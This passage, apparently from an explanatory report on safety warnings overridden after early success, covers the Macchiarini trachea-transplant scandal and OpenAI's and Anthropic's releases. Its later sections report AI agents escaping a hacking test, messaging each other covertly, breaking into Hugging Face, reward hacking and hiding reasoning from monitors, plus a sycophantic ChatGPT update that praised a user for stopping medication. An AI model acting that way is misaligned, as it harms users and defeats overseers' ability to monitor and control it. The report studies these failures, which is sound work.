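The scientific record took longer to correct. In December 2016 the institute found Macchiarini and three co-authors guilty of misconduct over the rat paper. *Retraction* (Sjöqvist, Jungebluth and colleagues, 2017) withdrew the paper the following March, citing technical problems. In June 2018 the institute asked journals to retract the six papers on windpipes. The Lancet did not retract its report of the 2008 donor transplant until October 2023, 14 years after Delaere's objection.

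### The 2018 ruling against a whistleblower

On June 25, 2018, the institute found seven researchers, including Grinnemo, guilty of misconduct in the six papers. It found Simonson and Corbascio "blameworthy", a lesser verdict. Fux had not written any of the papers, so the ruling did not cover him.

Ole Petter Ottersen, the new vice-chancellor, argued that an author who raised the alarm later was still responsible for the paper, The BMJ reports. He had a point, because the paper on Beyene made the operation look successful and every author had signed it. If authors could shed that responsibility by complaining later, they would have less reason to check a paper before signing it.

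But Grinnemo had contributed a short follow-up report and had asked for the papers' retraction four years before the institute did. The institute rejected his evidence in 2015. He had his name removed from the Lancet paper in March 2016, according to The Scientist's *Macchiarini Coauthor Removed From Paper*. An institution can hold a careless co-author responsible and still credit him for exposing the error. If it does not, co-authors, who are often the people best placed to discover fraud, have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

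All three say the verdict harmed their careers. Grinnemo won no grant of his own until 2022, and a university delayed his promotion. Simonson was in the few years after a doctorate when researchers can apply for junior grants, and he won none from the main Swedish funders. Corbascio gave up his research career and moved to Denmark in 2020 to work as a doctor. Nobody can say how many grants they would have won without the verdict, but funders' policies allowed them to refuse applications from researchers found guilty of misconduct.

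The doctors could not challenge the ruling in court. European Court of Human Rights' *Grinnemo and Others v. Sweden* (2023), the court's summary of their complaint, explains that Swedish law did not allow appeals against such decisions, and that an administrative court refused to make an exception. Their lawyers say that the institute acted as both prosecutor and judge in its own case. The European court had still not ruled by November 2025, when Centrum för rättvisa's *Lagarna som stänger dörren till rättvisan* (2025) described the case as pending. (A separate section deals with the legal protection of whistleblowers.)

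### Were the operations a last resort?

The hospital maintained that it had been treating severely ill people who had no other options, so the operations were *compassionate use*, an exceptional treatment given for humanitarian reasons, and needed no research approval. The facts partly supported this argument. American doctors had advised that only palliative care was left for Beyene, and the second patient's cancer would very probably have killed him in time. The third patient's infections seriously threatened her life.

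However, Asplund's team found that none of the three patients had been in immediate danger of death, so there had been time for an ethics board to consider each case. The team accepted that the surgeons had humanitarian motives, but said that these did not remove the need for review. Gerdin argued more simply that original work published in a scientific journal to spread knowledge is research in one form or another. The Lancet paper's title describes the work as a "proof-of-concept study".

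The courts disagreed about Macchiarini's defence. In June 2022 the Solna District Court convicted him of causing bodily harm to the third patient and gave him a suspended sentence. It acquitted him over the first two because it thought their condition made the operations defensible. The court thought that by the third operation he had seen enough to know that he should stop.

The Svea Court of Appeal rejected the defence for all three patients. On June 21, 2023, it convicted Macchiarini of three counts of aggravated assault, which requires intent under Swedish law, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal that October.

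### What depended on the early success

The best evidence that early success mattered comes from Macchiarini's recruitment. Asplund's team linked the institute's enthusiasm to the attention he had won with the donor transplant. It thought group thinking had "in all likelihood" helped people dismiss warnings from his former colleagues. It was less sure about the period before the operations, when group thinking "may also" have kept other doctors from asking hard questions. The team was judging these events in hindsight, but it had interviewed more than 60 people. It also described a culture in which staff were careful about criticising their superiors because they feared for their positions.

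It is harder to show that the donor transplant caused anyone to drop a safety check. The hospital treated the operations as medical care and did not think they needed an ethics review, so nobody cancelled one because of Castillo's apparent recovery. The misleading account of Beyene's recovery is more closely connected to the later harm. Asplund's team thought it might have kept people from questioning the operations on the other two patients.

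Macchiarini also had grants to protect. The Swedish Heart-Lung Foundation later asked the institute to return 1.1 million kronor that the foundation had awarded him for 2012 to 2014. His fame probably helped him win such grants, but the idea that anyone avoided a review or dismissed a complaint to keep the money is only an inference.

Concern for its reputation more plausibly explains the institute's response to the four doctors, though the evidence for this is also indirect. The institute had backed Macchiarini more strongly than the hospital had, and it kept him for more than two years after the hospital let him go. The hospital's staff were caring for the third patient, so at first they may have known more than the institute did. But if the doctors' account of the meeting on February 21, 2014, is right, ignorance cannot explain why Hamsten let the work in Russia continue.

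## OpenAI's releases from 2022 to 2025: good test scores against testers' doubts

Expert testers at OpenAI had less evidence than the four doctors in Stockholm, who could check Macchiarini's papers against patients' records. In April 2025, some of the testers said that a planned update to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, felt slightly off. Users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*.

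OpenAI has admitted that this launch was a mistake, so the main facts are not in dispute. Two earlier episodes are less certain, because most of the evidence about one comes from testimony in a lawsuit and much of the evidence about the other comes from anonymous sources.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, tried out a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model in India through its Bing search engine. OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but the board had not yet evaluated this version.

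Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described the episode under oath in federal court in Oakland on May 7, 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the model was not very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

She was worried about the kind of drift that Vaughan described at NASA. As with the plasmid that the San Francisco laboratory used too early, the skipped check might have found nothing. But when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to the public in 2023, it made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. These failures were not catastrophic, and a review might have missed them, but they suggest that the system had problems a review could have found.

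Reports of the testimony differ on which model was involved. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, the former board member Tasha McCauley testified that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had wrongly claimed that the company's lawyers saw no need for a safety review before GPT-4 Turbo launched in India. The article also mentions a separate complaint that Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 without a review, so there may have been two incidents.

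Campbell was not a neutral witness. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Altman, called her to testify, and she was one of 12 former employees behind a proposed brief in the same case (Fortune, 2025). But she also said things that helped OpenAI, including that its approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Her remark that the model posed little risk is more believable because it did not help Musk either.

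Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his view that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, and his answer assumed that Musk's lawyers had their facts right. The jury did not decide whether they did, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

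None of these reports explains why Microsoft went ahead before the review. The episode is therefore evidence that OpenAI's safety check did not reliably come first, but not that an early success was the reason.

### A letter that nearly everyone signed

TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Board members also believed he had misled them. Within days, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Under this pressure the board reinstated Altman, and most of the members who had opposed him left the board.

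Some of the people who signed the letter had serious doubts about Altman, although it looked like overwhelming support for him. Campbell told the court that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed at the time that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. After he came back, she worried that the new board members had less experience in AI safety than the ones they replaced.

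Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had written a memo against Altman and voted to remove him. He too signed the letter, and Fortune (2026) reports that he testified he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had helped document concerns about Altman and also signed, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. When Altman was dismissed, they were waiting for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff, and the company's collapse could have made those shares worth much less. Many presumably also thought Altman was a good chief executive. The letter covered only whether he should return, so employees, like Asch's students, could give the same answer for different reasons, and their signatures don't show which reasons they had.

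Campbell explained her signature two and a half years later, as a witness for the other side, and her memory of her motives may have changed. Even so, a manager who took the letter as proof that the staff had no safety concerns would have been wrong, because several of the people best placed to have such concerns did have them.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could work with speech and images as well as text. The release was the company's first big chance to apply new tests for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI defined a catastrophe as an event that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people.

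The Washington Post reported that summer, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that the testers had squeezed this work into one week. Three anonymous sources said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

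A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also asked not to be named, confirmed that they took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week had been enough to complete them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The two sides agreed on the length of the tests but not on whether the process had been good enough. The story about the party invitations comes only from the anonymous critics.

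The representative gave some details that support the company's position:

- In April he had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
- The team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch, so that it could start as soon as it had the final model.
- It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

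The fallback plan was a real safeguard. After a bad result, OpenAI would have released a different model instead of cancelling the launch, so the testers could have reported the result without being blamed for a delay. But someone still had to understand the results in time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was supposed to study the risk scores and advise the company's leaders, and the team had warned the group that it would have little time to do so.

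Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, which may have made the tests look like a formality. Early success usually has this effect, though the fixed date seems to have mattered more here. The Post did not report that the shortened tests had missed anything dangerous, but the representative said the team had told itself not to do it that way again, and Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

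### How OpenAI trained the April 2025 update

OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after its release, partly to change its personality and make it more helpful. It explains its method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, a week after the faulty update. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

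The score combines several *reward signals*. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight. If a user asks about a bad business idea, changing the weights can change whether an honest answer or a flattering one scores higher.

| | Main reward signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
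|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a shift of this kind. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

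The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Aidan McLaughlin, one of its model designers, also blamed the standing instructions the model received at launch, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

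### What the tests showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the launch for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewing more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

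| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between responses, and patterns of use | Users liked it |
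| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's principles | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process did not include one | None |

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The Times reports stronger doubts. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this as a problem of sycophancy.

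Both accounts could be accurate if testers used the word on Slack but not in their formal comments. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the company had a reason to make the warning sound vague, and once the launch had failed, employees had a reason to remember it as clearer than it was. Both accounts support the conclusion that the company decided to launch knowing that experts had told it something was wrong with the model's manner.

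### Why there was no test for sycophancy

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had started work on its own evaluations but had not added them to its launch process.

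Staff had also worried about emotional harm for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the company's technology sometimes gave disturbing and detailed answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She and others argued against letting Replika, an AI companion app, use OpenAI's model, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users had been foreseen.

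A more recent study, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the autumn of 2024, followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This means that a rise in use was not necessarily good for users, though it does not prove that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

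None of this was a warning about HH in particular, but OpenAI knew of the risk and had a rule against it. Poor information is therefore a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for the officials who licensed Cutter's polio vaccine without seeing its failed lots. However, OpenAI had no test for whether the new version broke the rule.

### The launch and the withdrawal

OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B tests. It decided to launch because users had responded well. The update reached everyone between April 24 and 25, and Altman announced that it had improved "intelligence and personality". Neither OpenAI's account nor the Times names who made the final decision. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release.

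Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Georgetown Law collected more worrying examples, including reports that the chatbot had endorsed decisions to stop taking medication. It praised one user, who said they had stopped taking theirs and were hearing radio signals through the walls, for "speaking your truth".

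By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Altman wrote that the company had "missed the mark", according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had said publicly that the "last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Even after the failure, OpenAI gave more weight to measured improvements than to a known problem with the model's behaviour, although the problem was presumably less severe in GG than in HH.

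Nobody has established how many people the April update harmed. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. It did not link those cases to the few days when HH was in use, and some of the conversations began earlier or continued for months.

### Why users' approval was weak evidence

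The good A/B test results could not show that the testers were wrong, though OpenAI treated the results and the testers' doubts as opposing evidence. Many people like flattery, so if the testers were right that the model was flattering people, the A/B tests would probably have gone well.

Suppose that, after hearing from the testers, the company had put the chance that the update was too flattering at 30%. Suppose also that users would prefer a flattering update 80% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. With these invented figures, learning that users preferred the update should have made the company slightly more worried about flattery, raising its estimate from 30% to 36%.

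OpenAI also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and counted similar ratings in its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval tends to score well on approval even if its answers haven't improved. The company then chose the version that stood out among several, and if flattery raised the scores, that choice favoured the more flattering versions. Users' approval was a surrogate endpoint, much like the suppression of irregular heartbeats in the arrhythmia trial.

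Like small drug trials, the tests could also miss rare harm. OpenAI says only that a small number of users took part in the test. If there were 50,000, and the update would cause a crisis in one user in 100,000, the test might well include no such case. The same rate among the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week would mean 5,000 crises. A thumbs-up after one answer also doesn't measure whether the advice turned out well a month later.

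The A/B tests produced numbers from many people, while the testers had an impression they could not quantify. Boisjoly had the same difficulty the night before the Challenger launch. By asking whether to "withhold" the update, OpenAI treated launching as the default and left the doubters to prove that it should be held back. They could not do that without the test for sycophancy, which the company had not finished.

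### Was it reasonable to launch anyway?

Expert testers can be wrong, and a company that stopped every launch that felt slightly off to someone might rarely release anything. The testers' warning stands out now partly because this launch failed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it has not said how often testers had doubts about an update that then caused no trouble.

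OpenAI could also reverse a bad update within about a day, so launching and watching what happens is more reasonable for a model than for a vaccine, which nobody can take back once a child has received it. But the company could not undo the advice the model had already given, and people in a crisis might act on it before OpenAI reversed the update.

Before deciding whether to launch the update, the company could have asked the testers what felt off and turned their answer into a small experiment. For example, it could have given the old and new versions the same 100 bad plans and counted how many each one praised. If the old version had praised 10 and the new one 30, the difference would have been more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The test would not have required a complete theory of sycophancy and would probably have taken days rather than months.

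The case is unusually direct evidence that a good early result can lead a company to override a warning, because OpenAI itself says it launched on the basis of users' positive response. But OpenAI did carry out the hands-on check before overruling it, and its process had never included a sycophancy test, so the case does not show that success led the company to cancel a planned test.

Commercial pressure is harder to separate from early success here than in the other cases because the success was itself commercial. By April 2025, OpenAI treated the share of people who returned each day or week as an important measure, and HH did well on it. Georgetown Law also points to the loss of safety staff and to reports that the company had cut the time for safety testing. Those changes may have weakened the process in general, but no one has shown that they stopped anyone from testing for sycophancy.

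### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before launch, and to explain even small updates and their known limitations to users.

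OpenAI's commitment to act on testers' judgement addressed the most important fault, because it recognised that testers' doubts could stop a launch even when no test had measured the problem. A new sycophancy test alone would have covered only the problem OpenAI had just discovered. But in its statement, OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a doubt was serious enough, or whether testers could block a release themselves. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to check them.

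There is better evidence that the product improved. In August OpenAI made GPT-5, which flatters users less, the default model. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen", according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This goal put the company under pressure to improve the same kind of measure that had made HH look good, though a rise in daily users would not by itself be a sign of flattery.

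OpenAI has since scrapped the launch of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that an OpenAI executive told British MPs the model "didn’t refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, meaning that it did not reliably behave as intended. By then the company had had serious incidents with its AI agents, so its managers had much more evidence than a few testers' sense that something was wrong.

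## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: warnings, incidents and halted work

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) OpenAI staff had seen agents break their limits as early as late May. Two employees had also warned executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests, according to The New York Times.

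Outsiders have investigated only part of this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Evidence about what staff decided in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI itself and from employees who spoke anonymously.

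### What staff saw before the break-in

The hacking test was itself a safety check, because OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched some safeguards off so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It had not meant the agents to reach the internet or exchange messages. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives the dates of the main decisions:

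| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a hacking test, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
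| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and began to block the weaknesses they knew about |
| July 7 | The first repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
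| July 19–20 | Another alert led responders to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, and the worst of the break-in took place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI therefore took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet, though only one team knew. OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. This is odd, because on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to a message board only eight days earlier.

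OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. The company also said in the post that weaknesses in how it had responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

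Some people at OpenAI may have had another warning in June. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving each other messages on a German wiki. Outside researchers found that the messages stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site. They concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down, and OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose the episode. If the researchers are right, someone at the company stopped agents for unauthorised communication only weeks before the break-in. But they inferred this from the timing of the visits, which is fairly weak evidence.

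### The employees' e-mails

On September 29, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests or keeping them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Straits Times also published the article, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

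The reporters saw messages in which the employees explained their worries, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the workers themselves, who spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to talk. The Times did not give the dates of the e-mails or name the executives who answered. According to the text in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, though this does not show that either of them answered the e-mails.

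Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the Times printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's own account supports the employees on the main point. The company already had a system that checks a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI used this system on many large training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests that led to the break-in. In its blog post, OpenAI estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents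 breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. The employees may also have had a different kind of monitoring in mind. Still, they had warned about poor monitoring during tests, and the agents then escaped during a test without the improved monitoring.

Outside security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had not welcomed their warnings either. In July, researchers from the company Hacktron reported that they had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey at first criticised them, writing that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to prove it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Other researchers described Stuckey as responsive, and the flaw Hacktron found is not known to have contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

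### A release date, a lost warning or early success

The release date is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because executives reportedly gave it as their reason for not slowing the tests. It might explain why monitoring was still missing in the summer. However, the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model in the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, did go on sale, so a deadline may have affected the test indirectly. Nobody has reported that the on-call staff were thinking about a release date on June 27.

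The best explanation for why OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7 is that its leaders had not been told that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet since May. They thought they were dealing with a security flaw in one piece of software, and they responded sensibly by blocking the flaw, withdrawing the agents' access and telling the software's supplier. If they had known what the agents had been doing, they would have had reason to doubt that this was enough, because agents that had found one way out might look for another. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, the most visible evidence of the agents' cooperation.

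As in the hidden profile experiments, each group could have made a defensible decision on the facts it had. To use invented figures, suppose that one unusual event in 50 means that agents are seriously out of control. Each of the three signs (the messages in May, the network activity in June and the takeover in July) is five times as likely when agents are out of control as when they are not. A group that knows of one sign should then put the chance that agents are out of control at about 9%, and a group that knows of all three should put it at about 72%. The 72% figure is too high if the signs had a common cause, as they probably did, but someone who had seen all three should still have been much more worried than someone who had seen one.

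Lost information is a much weaker explanation for the decision of June 27, because the responders knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network, and the on-call staff still advised letting the test run. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning. They may have thought hacking was normal in a hacking test, which would make a real escape hard to recognise. They may also have hesitated to interrupt a safety check. Without knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was careless or an understandable mistake.

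It is also unclear who could have stopped the test. The on-call staff gave advice, and after the incident OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about who could halt a run and who could approve a restart. This suggests that the authority to stop a run had been vague, though companies often tighten rules after an accident whether or not the old ones were to blame.

Of the possible explanations, early success has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the closed environment before the incident. Like the shuttle's record of warm launches, that validation did not cover later conditions, when more capable agents found flaws that nobody knew about. But there is no evidence that anyone cited the validation when deciding to let the test continue.

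Good scores may have hidden the problem in another way. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype. Anyone who judged the model by its rewards would have mistaken some of this cheating for progress. Again, this shows only that success could have misled people at OpenAI.

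The test's design also mattered. OpenAI gave some agents very large amounts of computing time to work on tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks, out of 898 in total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had already solved. OpenAI could have reduced the danger by removing the unsolved tasks or limiting how long agents worked on them, even if no warning had reached the right person.

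The evidence suggests that pressure to release models contributed to poor monitoring of the tests, and that OpenAI then restarted them without connecting its own warnings. The first claim depends heavily on the two employees. The second rests on OpenAI's account, which is more believable because it is unflattering, though a company can also more easily admit that it lost a warning than that its executives rejected one.

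### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on July 20 and all training and use of the prototype on July 25. That day, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might have crossed a danger threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI had reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with this family of models, but on July 29 it found and stopped another version.

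In August OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including models that had not taken part in the break-in. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The company says the work caused significant cost and delay. The large run was still on hold on August 26.

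OpenAI also now gives staff 30 minutes to establish that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff had found that the alert was genuine and still let the test run. The new rule will help only if the monitoring system rates the right alerts as severe, and if nobody punishes staff for pausing a test that turns out to be harmless.

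In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the safeguards introduced in August and reached the internet. When staff reviewed older records, they found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. The company again paused training of its most advanced models. There are no reports that the same kind of event stopped any tests in May.

The Hugging Face break-in is the most obvious reason for the change, and this explanation fits Madsen and Desai's finding that rocket-launching organisations learned more from failures than from successes. But OpenAI was also under much more outside pressure by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's new caution came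 from what it learned and how much from fear of another public failure.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to the Times article in DT Next. This is the clearest case of OpenAI withholding a release after a warning from its staff.

The outcome was the opposite of the one in April 2025, when OpenAI released the ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts. The company may have been keeping the promise it made after that failure. But the break-in had made the danger easy to imagine, so the decision does not show that OpenAI would now stop a release over an expert's doubt alone.

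OpenAI has not published the discussion, so it is unclear whether the researchers had to argue for it. If the executives agreed as soon as they heard the concerns, this was a safety check working as intended, with no real dissent.

The company also did not have to give up the model's abilities for good, because it could keep working on the model and release a successor later. This makes shelving a model easier than abandoning a drug, although missing a release date can still be expensive when competitors are about to launch their own.

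### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. After the Hugging Face incident, it disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Axios reported that Meta made a similar admission in the same weeks.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had also delayed *pre-training* for a recent model to allow time for more security work. Pre-training is the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. A delay at that stage is unusual because the model does not exist yet, so nobody can have found a fault in it. Anthropic was responding to a risk it expected, as Berg was when he postponed his experiment in 1971. But the spokesperson did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted, so outsiders can't judge how much Anthropic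 gave up by waiting.

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that an AI developer can interrupt its most valuable work. They are weaker evidence that a developer will do so before something goes wrong, because OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. In each case, the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

### The staff dispute of November 2026

On November 24, Axios published Mills's report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Her sources said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests.

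Two dozen is a lot of anonymous sources for one story, but it is a small share of the staff at the two companies, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute, but not of what most employees think.

An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. These successes made the employees who spoke to Mills feel less safe, although such results usually make a team feel safer. The employees reasoned that a model that can solve problems no one has solved may also get around controls in ways no one has thought of.

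They thought the danger was growing for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, so more capable models also get better at cheating, as OpenAI had found. Second, the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or to write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

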